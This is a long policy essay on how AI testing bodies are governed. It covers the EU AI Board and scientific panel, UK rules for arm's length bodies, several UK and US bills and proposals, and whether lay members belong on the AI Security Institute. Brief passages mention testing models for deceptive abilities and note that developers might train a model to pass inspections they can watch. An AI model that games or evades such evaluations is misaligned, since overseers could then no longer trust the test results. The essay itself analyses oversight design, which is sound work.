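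Article 65 sets up the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. Representatives need relevant expertise and enough authority to coordinate their country's regulators, so they will nearly always be officials. One of them chairs the meetings. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat.

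Under Article 66 the Board advises the Commission and the member states and helps them apply the Act consistently. It can issue opinions and recommendations. It doesn't appoint the head of the AI Office, approve the Office's budget or make its enforcement decisions, so despite its name it is an advisory committee of governments. A country could appoint a layperson to the Board only if that person had the powers of a senior regulator.

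The Commission chooses the members of the advisory forum in Article 67 from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's fundamental rights and cyber security agencies and three European standards organisations have permanent places. The forum meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report.

A consumer group could get one of its staff onto the forum. But the Commission must choose people with recognised expertise in AI, so the group would have to send its technology specialist, who would be a stakeholder member. A pensioner who had lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm would have a very good reason to take part but would probably not meet the expertise requirement.

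Article 68 provides for a scientific panel to support enforcement. Its members must have current scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, and declare their interests publicly. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places.

The panel has the most influence of the three groups over the testing of individual models. If its experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to.

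The panel's members would pass the half of a lay test that concerns ties to AI companies, but they can't pass the rest because they are required to be experts. That requirement is reasonable for a group whose job is to spot technical danger. The EU could add a group of ordinary citizens without changing the Office's legal status. The Commission has some experience of this, as it brought together about 150 randomly chosen people in 2023 to make recommendations on virtual worlds. Like the panel, they could only advise.

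The table gathers the results for the bodies in this section.

| Legal form | Example | Legal personality | Governing board | Lay seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task for a minister, carried out by a unit | Investment Security Unit | No | No | None |
| Executive agency | UK Space Agency, before its merger | No | Sometimes, but a minister can usually change it | None in law, though a minister can appoint lay people |
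| Single office-holder | Information Commissioner | Yes | No | None, but the law can require a lay office-holder |
| Corporation with a board | Information Commission | Yes | Yes | None reserved |
| Corporation with a board | ARIA | Yes | Yes, with a non-executive majority | None reserved |
| Corporation with a board and a lay rule | HFEA | Yes | Yes | Chair, deputy and more than half of the others |
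| Unit with outside committees | EU AI Office | No | No | None |

The table leaves out one other British form, the non-ministerial department, which can combine a board with civil service staff, as the Food Standards Agency does. This might suit a testing institute that wanted a board but had to stay within the Crown to handle secrets. The Treasury considers such departments "rarely the right solution", a view the Cabinet Office guidance repeats, because Parliament worries that moving work out of ordinary departments weakens accountability.

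### The tests for a new UK body

Before ministers can announce a new arm's length body, they have to satisfy the government's own rules. The Cabinet Office guidance allows a new one only as a "last resort", and only if its work meets at least one of three tests:

- The work is technical and needs outside expertise.
- The work has to be politically impartial, and the public has to be able to see that it is.
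- Someone independent of ministers has to do the work in order to establish facts or figures with integrity.

The AI Security Institute could make a good case on all of them. It hires specialists the civil service doesn't normally employ, and its measurements of what AI can do are worth less if people suspect a minister has adjusted them. Its case on political impartiality is a little weaker, because it also works on national priorities that ministers choose.

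Even if a proposed body passes a test, the department must also consider whether it could do the work itself, give it to an existing body, set up something temporary or rely on a committee of experts. This could be the hardest part for the institute, because it already does its work inside a department and successive governments have presented it as a success, which makes it harder to argue that it needs to be anything else.

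The best answer is probably that the institute's freedom to publish depends on ministers' goodwill. According to the guidance, independence can be important, but it comes from the rules on how a body operates and doesn't depend on its legal form. An official could reply that the institute needs a published promise that ministers won't block its findings, which would cost much less than setting up a corporation. That reply is somewhat persuasive, although a government can drop a promise more quietly than it can repeal an Act.

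If the department still wants a new body, its policy team sends the proposal to the department's specialists on public bodies, who rate it red, amber or green according to how likely it is to count as an arm's length body. Cabinet Office officials check the rating. The department then writes a full business case covering costs, alternatives and how the body will be governed. Its Secretary of State writes to the Cabinet Office minister and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury for approval. The department must publish the business case afterwards, with any sensitive parts removed.

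The public would probably first see a detailed plan for an institute's board in that document. The guidance tells departments to follow the principles of good corporate governance but doesn't ask them to consider lay members, so an official could complete every step without considering any.

The AI Security Institute would face two further complications. Under the guidance, new bodies should be at least 60 miles from central London unless they have an "unequivocal business need" to be there. That also rules out Oxford and Cambridge, and many AI researchers live in one of the three cities. The Cabinet Office, which hosts the institute, also approves new bodies, so its minister, Louise Haigh, would have to agree to let the institute go.

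### Current policy on arm's length bodies

Haigh is unlikely to be enthusiastic about putting an AI safety institute in law. In November 2026 she told business leaders that previous governments had "outsourced" accountability to unelected regulators and arm's length bodies so that politicians could blame others when things went wrong (Haigh 2026, *CBI Keynote Speech*).

She also confirmed to Sky News that the number of such bodies would fall and that the government was considering "devolving, dissolving, and bringing back into departments", according to London Loves Business' *Natural England faces abolition as ministers prepare sweeping assault on quangos*.

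The policy predates Burnham's government. In April 2025 ministers began a review of every arm's length body, on the presumption that each would close, merge or return to its department unless there was a compelling reason to keep it separate. The Cabinet Office published the review's principles in *Hundreds of quangos to be examined for potential closure*. Under them, ministers should control policy of national importance, bodies shouldn't duplicate a department's work, and the need to engage stakeholders doesn't justify a separate body. Independent advice can stay at arm's length where there is a clear justification.

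That last principle matters for lay seats, because wanting the public on the board is almost exactly the kind of reason for making the institute a corporation that ministers have ruled out. The argument from independent advice has a better chance. The review also spared bodies that scrutinise the government, but the institute mostly scrutinises companies.

Ministers extended the same principles to new bodies. Anna Turley, then a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed this in an answer in March 2026 and said the approvals process hadn't changed since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Arms Length Bodies*, 2026). In July 2026 Burnham's Cabinet agreed to consider whether existing bodies should hand their work to local leaders or departments (Dunton, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*, 2026).

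Governments still create new bodies, and they seem to set aside the "last resort" rule when they really want one. Turley told MPs in February 2026 that ministers had announced ten since July 2024 to deliver Labour's manifesto. By November, *The blob* (Evans, 2026) counted at least 15 that the government had set up since 2024, including Great British Energy and the Independent Football Regulator. Evans works on a review of these bodies for the think tank Policy Exchange and wants fewer of them, but the two figures are compatible, since his is later and may use different criteria.

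Despite their different politics, Evans and Haigh make much the same objection, that voters can remove a minister but not the head of an arm's length body. Voters can't remove a lay board member either. The objection is serious when a body makes political choices, such as where to allow housing. It is weaker for a body that reports facts, because voters can't punish a minister over a test result they never see.

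The Institute for Government argued in 2023 that the "last resort" policy had led ministers to abolish useful bodies and choose worse ways of delivering services, and it proposed broader tests. *Rules over public bodies should be re-written, IFG says* (Owen, 2023) reports that the existing tests hadn't changed since 2010.

All of this is government policy, which doesn't bind Parliament. MPs could add a corporation with a lay majority to an AI bill even if it failed the three tests, though ministers with a majority in the Commons could probably stop them. The corporation would be harder to close than an agency, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a lay seat to survive a change of minister. When it announced the 2025 review, the Cabinet Office complained that the difficulty of changing the legislation behind individual bodies had hampered earlier reforms.

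## What current proposals in the UK and the US would set up

Most proposals for AI testing laws in the UK and the US concentrate on powers, such as a right to test a model before its release or to block it. Their backers have given much less attention to the body that would hold those powers. An American proposal comes closest to reserving seats for outsiders, and it would create an organisation funded by the AI industry.

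### The bill the British government promised

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the government would legislate within a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. It would also turn the institute into an arm's length body, which Kyle said would give it the independence to act in the interests of British citizens.

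Kyle could have kept this part of his promise without a bill by making the institute an executive agency. But he stressed independence, which suggests he meant a more separate body, though not necessarily one with a board.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* set out a similar idea in more detail. The think tank wanted the institute to become an independent, technical arm's length body that would improve the science of testing advanced AI, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of models and their developers. It firmly opposed making the institute a regulator. Such a body would have its own identity but no power over companies, unlike the Investment Security Unit, which has that power but no separate identity.

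Kyle's bill was repeatedly delayed. In 2025 a peer asked whether the government would publish its consultation on the bill in September. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that "it will not be September" and that he could confirm nothing more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*. Kyle moved to another department that September. In October a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year. The witness expected the bill to do little about systems like ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

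The UK government had not introduced an AI bill by autumn 2026 and showed no sign of doing so under Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The British proposals that have a text come from backbenchers, peers and campaigners.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in November 2023, the month the government launched the institute. As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require the Secretary of State to make regulations creating an AI Authority. The Authority would check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy. It would also accredit independent auditors, and any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let those auditors examine its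 systems.

The Authority would not have tested models itself, and the bill doesn't mention the institute, so the two would have existed side by side. Holmes told the Lords in March 2024 that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to *Second Reading* (2024) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

The bill has no clause on a board, a chair, a chief executive or how any of them would be appointed. The minister who wrote the regulations would decide all of that, and could set up a corporation with a lay majority or give the whole job to a single commissioner. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations, but they normally can't amend them, only accept or reject them. A peer who wanted two lay seats would therefore have to get them into the bill itself or persuade the minister. The minister "must" create the Authority, but the bill sets no deadline.

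The same clause lets the minister dissolve the Authority by regulations, after consulting whoever he or she considers appropriate. This is an unusually weak statutory footing, because the minister could close the Authority without a new Act, needing only one vote in each House on regulations that neither could amend.

Clause 6 of Holmes's bill would require the Authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" about the opportunities and risks of AI. The Authority would also have to consult the public on the best way to do this, taking account of what other countries do. Another clause includes education to help individuals "express views" as the rules develop.

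A member of the public could tell the Authority that she was worried about face recognition in shops and suggest that it run a citizens' assembly on the subject. The Authority would have a legal duty to run some programme of this kind, which the institute doesn't have now. But clause 6 doesn't require the Authority to follow what people tell it, or to explain why it hasn't. A member of a governing board could at least vote against a decision and ask for the minutes to record that vote.

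The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. The general election that summer stopped it from becoming law in that Parliament. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's tracking page lists no later stage.

### A petition for a statutory institute

In May 2025, a petition titled "Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body" opened on Parliament's website. Early on it had 15 signatures, and Parallel Parliament (2025) projected a final total of 84. A petition needs 10,000 before the government has to respond.

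The petition's title asks for a statutory body, but its text is almost entirely about powers. The petitioner wanted the institute to have legal authority to evaluate models before public release and block any that pose a threat, with its own teams inside other regulators. The text doesn't cover a board, a legal personality separate from the department, or any role for the public.

The petitioner also thought that a legal mandate would protect the institute's impartiality and longevity. The claim about longevity is fairly convincing, since ministers find it harder to close a body named in an Act. The claim about impartiality is doubtful. If the institute could block a model worth billions of pounds, the developer would have a strong reason to lobby the minister who would still control the institute. If anything, the institute would need more protection from pressure than it does now, when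 it only tests and advises.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group, has published a draft with the same main features, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services or the government. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

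The draft gives nearly all the powers to the Home Secretary. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, demand documents and require access to its AI systems. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that broke the law, and could also give an emergency direction to a company that had broken no law if a system's abilities came close to threatening national security. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

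Clause 31 of the draft would let the Home Secretary make regulations choosing an existing public authority to carry out enforcement on his or her behalf. The draft would not create a new body. The Home Secretary would remain responsible for how the authority did the work and could still use the same powers. If the authority had a board with lay members, the board would supervise staff who were using the Home Secretary's powers, and the Home Secretary could act without it.

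The draft doesn't mention the AI Security Institute, but if it became law, the institute's testers could take part in inspections immediately, without any change to the institute's legal status. During an inspection, a company would have to let anyone the Home Secretary had engaged for the purpose operate and test its system. Inspectors could also order the company not to watch or record the tests, which would stop developers from training a model to pass them.

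The public might learn less from these tests than it does from the institute's voluntary ones. The Home Secretary could disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions", and only those that he or she thought necessary for the purposes of the law. There is a good reason for this limit, since a detailed report could reveal how the test works. But the institute now publishes a fair amount of its research, and under the draft a minister would decide what to publish instead of the testers.

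ControlAI's draft would give Parliament most of the scrutiny. The Home Secretary would have to send Parliament an assessment of the precautions required of developers and review it at least every six months. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would see the government's full emergency plans. The public could read a register of the main suppliers of computing power, and anyone who knew of an offence could report it through a protected channel. The draft doesn't set up a board or provide for lay members.

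Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq, it was unlikely to get much further, because it had no government support and private members' bills rarely become law. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a problem, and a ban on an entire line of research probably does that better than a clause about who sits on a board.

### What two parliamentary committees want

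Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work. People harmed in the gaps can have nowhere to complain. The committee heard, for example, about AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

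The regulator would be a single, independent statutory oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and could impose sanctions. It would also test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights*. This testing would overlap with the work of the AI Security Institute, which already tests models before release where the companies allow it. The human rights committee also wanted the institute to have a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

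The proposal would give ordinary people a role by making the body the central point of contact for concerns about AI. A worker whom software had wrongly accused of slacking could report it there instead of working out which of several regulators to try. This could well be more useful to her than having a lay member on the board. But her complaint would be about one employer and wouldn't give her any influence over which systems the body tested.

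In evidence given in February 2026, some existing regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator and stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology, Computer Weekly reported. Ludlam and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Brabners, similarly worried that a central body might not know enough about how each industry uses AI. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti countered that medicines also raise questions about privacy and human rights, and that nobody would dream of having no medicines regulator.

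Her comparison is reasonable for powers, but it doesn't settle the legal form. Britain's medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, yet it is only an executive agency of the health department. A strong AI regulator could also be an executive agency.

The second committee, Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had trouble getting a meeting with the institute in the summer. In November 2026 it published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, an association for technology lawyers.

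This committee also wants a new regulator, separate from the institute. It would have the power to pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service that nobody could make safe. The report proposes that ministers decide which risks society should accept, because Parliament can hold them to account. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

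Under this plan the institute would stay roughly as it is, a group of testers whose findings other people act on. The testers could still work quickly, and a company might speak more openly to them than to a regulator. But a company that expects its regulator to see every result may not speak openly to the testers or the regulator, so the committee was probably right to ask for legal access as well.

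The two committees differ on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel said a single regulator should "set policy" as well as enforce it. Byrne's committee left the decision about acceptable risk to ministers. Who sits on the regulator's board matters much more under Sobel's proposal, because the board might decide, for instance, whether police may use a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with Black faces. Under Byrne's, a lay member who thought the acceptable risk was too high would have to raise it with a minister, as any voter can.

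### The British government's position

Byrne wrote to the government about AI regulation in September 2026, after a report that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he hadn't sent such a letter but had published an article in *The Times*. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He neither promised nor ruled out a bill, and he didn't mention the institute's legal status.

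The government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November but came at least three days late. The Society for Computers & Law reported that ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the institute, and that they would keep the existing laws under review.

Burnham has put more effort into an international agreement. On 30 November he set out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept and hopes to agree as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, one of them is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Britain could write that into its own law without waiting for other countries. Byrne's committee had warned the same month that pursuing a global deal must not delay safeguards at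 home.

One reason to wait is that the leading developers are mostly American, and if they ignored a British law, the institute might lose the access it has now. But Kyle's 2024 promise to make the existing agreements binding was modest, and after two years of delay the institute has the same voluntary access, while the models have become much more capable. Burnham's ministers have said they want fewer arm's length bodies, so even if they bring in a bill, it is more likely to give powers to a minister than to set up a corporation with a board.

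### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress tried to put the American institute into law in 2024. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, led by the Democrat Maria Cantwell, would have required the head of NIST to establish the institute and appoint its director. The institute would have helped companies and federal agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have set up a similar centre at NIST under a different name, supported by a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups.

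Committees in both chambers approved their bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Both would have stopped a Commerce Secretary from simply closing the institute, but they would have done much less for its independence. Under the Senate bill, the director would still have worked for officials appointed by the president. Organisations in a consortium can contribute, but they have no vote on the centre's budget or who leads it.

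In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit to a testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. That would solve the access problem that both the British and American institutes have. It would also move the most important testing from NIST to a department that already handles nuclear secrets, and put a Cabinet secretary and the secretary's staff in charge of it.

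All three bills follow the American habit of giving a new duty to an existing department under a single official. Two proposals that appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026 would instead put several people at the top of an institution.

### A commission with several members

On 11 September, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, called for an AI Regulatory Commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) offers sixteen short notes on its design, which he called preliminary and tentative. He preferred a body with several members and a chair, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to one with a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top. He suggested five members.

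Sunstein's commission would investigate companies, require reports from them, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He was unsure whether it should license AI systems or whether companies should have to fund it. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in a secret and a public version.

The commission would be a kind of governing board, but it would work very differently from the British boards. Commissioners at American agencies generally work full time and make the regulatory decisions themselves, rather than supervising a separate chief executive. A hospital manager who joined an AI commission would have to give up her job and spend her week reading about model evaluations and voting on fines. After a few years she would know the field well and might no longer count as a layperson.

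Sunstein doesn't specify who would choose the members or what backgrounds they should have. The president usually nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Congress often limits how many can belong to one political party (no more than three of the five at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission), which balances the parties but doesn't limit members' ties to the industry.

He would also like the commission to be independent, so that the president couldn't dismiss a member over a disagreement. But he thinks the Supreme Court has recently made this close to impossible for anything except the Federal Reserve, the central bank. As a fallback, he suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, though nobody could enforce that promise in court.

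If the president can remove commissioners at will, that power affects any reserved seat in an American agency. Congress could require that one of the five commissioners has never worked for an AI company, but she may hesitate before voting to publish something that embarrasses the president. The UK Parliament could give such a member more protection by limiting the grounds for removal, as it did for the embryology authority.

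Sunstein's plan would give the public a firm right to comment on the commission's proposed rules. The commission would follow the ordinary federal procedure, which requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and respond to the significant points or risk losing in court. The procedure doesn't cover the choice of which model to test, so a body that only tests models would rarely have to use it.

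### The FINRA model and its public governors

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July 2026 for an American standards body for advanced AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and must follow its rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

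Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the US. The American centre already runs similar tests, so the new body would compete with it or replace part of it. The new body would have far more money and, eventually, compulsory access to models.

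FINRA is the only model among these proposals that reserves seats for people outside the industry. It is a private corporation, so it did not need Congress to create its board. Its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on the board, but FINRA can change them with the SEC's approval. Federal law requires only that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue shares, and have no association with a brokerage.

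FINRA defines "public" more loosely than a strict lay rule would. Its by-laws look at a person's business ties to brokers and to bodies like FINRA, and past employment matters only for about a year, so someone who spent thirty years as a stockbroker could become a public governor not long after retiring. Under the rule for the embryology authority's chair, by contrast, a single year as a registered doctor disqualifies a person for life. A FINRA-style rule for AI would admit a researcher who had left OpenAI two years ago, even if he still held shares in it, unless the drafters added a separate rule on shares.

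FINRA also chooses its board differently. Its member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the board itself appoints the public ones. This means no minister or president can fill the board with friends, which is an advantage in Washington in 2026. But a board that appoints its own public governors will tend to choose people it is comfortable with, and voters can object only through the SEC.

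The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a related risk, "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest can change after they join and the board's priorities gradually shift with them. A professor of public health might join an AI board with no ties to any developer, but three years later her laboratory might depend on a developer's grant while she still holds a public seat. A rule that checks members only when they are appointed would miss this, so the drafters would need to include regular declarations of interests and a duty to resign or stand aside.

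Vinh Nguyen, who wrote the article with Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three think a FINRA-style body could work, but they don't think a public majority is enough to make it independent when the industry funds it. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose products they rated.

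The proposed remedy is to separate the sources of funding. Nobody with an interest in AI companies would fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs benchmarks for AI. This is a sensible addition to public seats, because governors will find it hard to vote against four companies when they know next year's budget depends on them.

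They also doubt that people would trust a body that tested for the worries of industry and the security services but left out jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's list of dangerous abilities has the same limit. If the founding rules confined the body to cyber attacks, biology and deception, a majority of public governors could vote on how to test for those but couldn't add a study of job losses. So what the body is allowed to study matters to public governors almost as much as the number of seats they hold.

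### The same questions for each design

The table compares the three proposals that have enough text to answer the questions. It also includes the petition, and FINRA because Hassabis offered it as the model. "Not stated" means that the text does not address the question.

| Proposal | New legal person? | Governing board? | Who appoints? | Lay seats? | Other public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
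| Holmes's bill (2023 text) | Left to regulations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Programme of public engagement |
| Petition (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ControlAI's draft bill (2026) | No, the Home Secretary may use an existing authority | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Protected channel for whistleblowers, public register |
| Sunstein's commission (2026) | New agency, legal status not stated | Yes, perhaps five members | Not stated | Not stated | Comments on proposed rules |
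| FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan | Yes, a private corporation | Yes | Board appoints public governors, firms elect some industry ones | Majority over industry, but on a looser test than "lay" | Comments on proposed rules, through the SEC |

Adding a lay seat would take much more work under some of these proposals than others. Holmes's bill would need a clause making the Authority a corporation and setting the membership of its board, and a peer could copy almost all of that clause from existing Acts. ControlAI's draft has no institution to attach a board to, so it would need a whole new part. Congress could add a one-sentence qualification for one or two of Sunstein's commissioners, but it couldn't stop the president from removing them.

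A FINRA-style body would need the smallest change, since the model already includes public seats. The drafters would have to extend the one-year limit on past employment, perhaps to five years or a lifetime, and add shares in AI companies to the list of disqualifying ties. They could do that before the body opened. The companies would probably accept a few public seats readily, because they need people to trust the results, but they would be more likely to fight over who could fill them.

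## Whether lay members would have anything to decide at a testing institute

A FINRA-style body would eventually run tests that companies must take before a release, so its public governors would have plenty to vote on. The AI Security Institute can't block a model's release, so a layperson would be useful there only if its staff make choices that don't depend on technical skill, and they make several during a single evaluation.

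### One evaluation from start to finish

A testing institute has to choose which harms to look for. A few months after it opened, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described how it had done this. It drew up its list of risks after talking to industry and academia, and favoured risks that were "both significant and plausible" and that its own staff or partners could study. Experts are the right people to judge whether a risk is plausible, but whether it is more significant than another depends partly on what people care about.

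One of the institute's early studies shows why this choice matters. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers to them. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It usually recommended that the less affluent teenager become a historian. A year later Peter Kyle renamed the institute and said its scientists were not deciding what counts as bias. That was a decision about priorities, not about whether the study was sound, and a headteacher could have argued about it with Kyle on equal terms.

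The staff also have to choose which models to test, because they can't test them all. In 2024 they estimated how dangerous a model might be from the computing power used to train it and the number of people who would be able to use it. This is mostly a technical matter.

Next, the testers need access to a company's models. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, The New York Times reported. An access agreement has to cover what the testers need from the company and what they will keep confidential in return. How much to keep confidential is partly a question of values, since the public loses out from the secrecy.

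Specialists do nearly all the work in the next stage, testing. They can start with automated sets of questions, which are broad but shallow, and use the answers to choose areas for human experts to examine more closely. The experts then try to break the model's safeguards. In other studies, researchers compare what people can do with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine, or they give the model a long task to complete alone. A layperson couldn't have helped to build Zero Energy, for example. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes it as a simulated company network that took the institute five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours.

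There are two exceptions. Studies with human volunteers raise ethical questions, which is why British health research committees include lay members. The tests themselves can also create risks. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that researchers halted one exercise with Mythos after about an hour.

Then someone has to judge how serious the result is. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so the attack was easier than it would be against a well-run company. But the models also did original security research of a kind the institute hadn't seen before, and the institute concluded that their real abilities probably went beyond what it had reported. Only experts can weigh those two considerations. Deciding whether a doubtful finding justifies a warning is a different matter. In their November letter, the institute's directors chose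 to warn Andy Burnham despite their uncertainty. Someone more worried about a false alarm than a late warning might have written a much milder letter on the same evidence.

The staff share problems with the developer, who tries to fix them, and report the most important ones to ministers. This leaves little to decide unless someone wants to delay one of these steps.

Finally, the institute chooses what to publish. In 2024 it said it would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and publish only some results, leaving out commercial and security secrets. That May it wouldn't name the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By 2026 it was much more open. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it named both OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy. Publishing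 a result can help a hospital prepare for an attack, but it can also help an attacker choose a model, and it may embarrass a company that the institute relies on for access.

| Step | What technical skill can settle | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harms and models | Which harms are plausible and which models might cause them | Which harms matter most |
| Agree access | What the testers need | How much confidentiality to offer |
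| Run tests | Nearly everything | How to treat volunteers, and how much risk a test may create |
| Judge severity | What the model can do, and how sure the testers are | How much doubt is compatible with a warning |
| Tell the developer and ministers | What they need to know to act | Little |
| Publish | Which details would help an attacker | Whether the benefit to the public is worth the risk |

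### The argument against lay seats

The case against lay seats at an institute like this goes roughly as follows:

1. Lay members are useful where a body decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. A testing institute doesn't decide that.
3. So lay seats belong at a regulator, and a testing institute doesn't need them.

The argument's supporters have in mind bodies such as the embryology authority, which has a lay majority and licenses clinics. The AI institute has no licensing power. Under the plan from Liam Byrne's Commons committee, ministers rather than the institute would set the acceptable level of risk.

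The conclusion follows only if lay members are useful nowhere else, but they can also notice conflicts of interest that people in the field have stopped noticing, or ask why a result is still secret after six months.

The claim that the institute doesn't decide acceptable risk is also open to doubt, though it is correct about releases. When the institute leaves a harm out of its programme, there may be nobody else in government who can test an unreleased model for it, and the company will probably go ahead as if the risk were acceptable. These omissions matter most for unreleased models and for tests that only a well-funded team can run. A university can test a public chatbot for biased career advice without anyone's permission.

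The decision whether to publish is a stronger counterexample. If the institute finds that a model's safeguards are easy to break and doesn't publish the finding, a council about to buy the model can't take the risk into account, so the institute has in effect made part of the council's decision.

The institute's new work on standards may weaken the claim further. Burnham has asked it to publish proposals for international standards, and writing a standard for adequate safeguards requires deciding how much danger can remain once a company has met it. If other countries adopt the standard, the institute will have helped to set an acceptable level of risk even though it is not a regulator.

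So the argument counts against lay involvement in designing tests, running them and interpreting the scores, which is most of what the institute does, but not in choosing which harms to test for or deciding whether to publish.

### The argument for lay seats

The case in favour has more premises and is a bit harder to assess:

1. Choosing which harms to test and which results to publish involves values.
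2. Public money pays for the institute to make those choices.
3. People with no stake in the field should share in choices about values that public money pays for.
4. So lay members should have seats where the institute makes those choices.

The evaluation above bears out the claim about values. The claim about money is simply a fact.

The principle that people without a stake should share in such choices is too broad. Public money also pays for the Met Office and for the civil servants who vet company takeovers, and both make some choices that involve values, but hardly anyone thinks each of them needs a lay member.

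A better argument for lay members would rely on who makes the choices now. The institute's technical staff come from academia, AI safety organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in September 2026. Industry and academia helped to shape the agenda in 2024, and the institute didn't mention asking the public. There's no reason to doubt the staff's sincerity, since many took a pay cut to work there. But people who chose this career because they worry about engineered pandemics will probably rank those above unfair career advice. A lay member, such as a bus driver, might agree with that ranking, but the staff would have to explain it to her first.

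### The reply that ministers already do this

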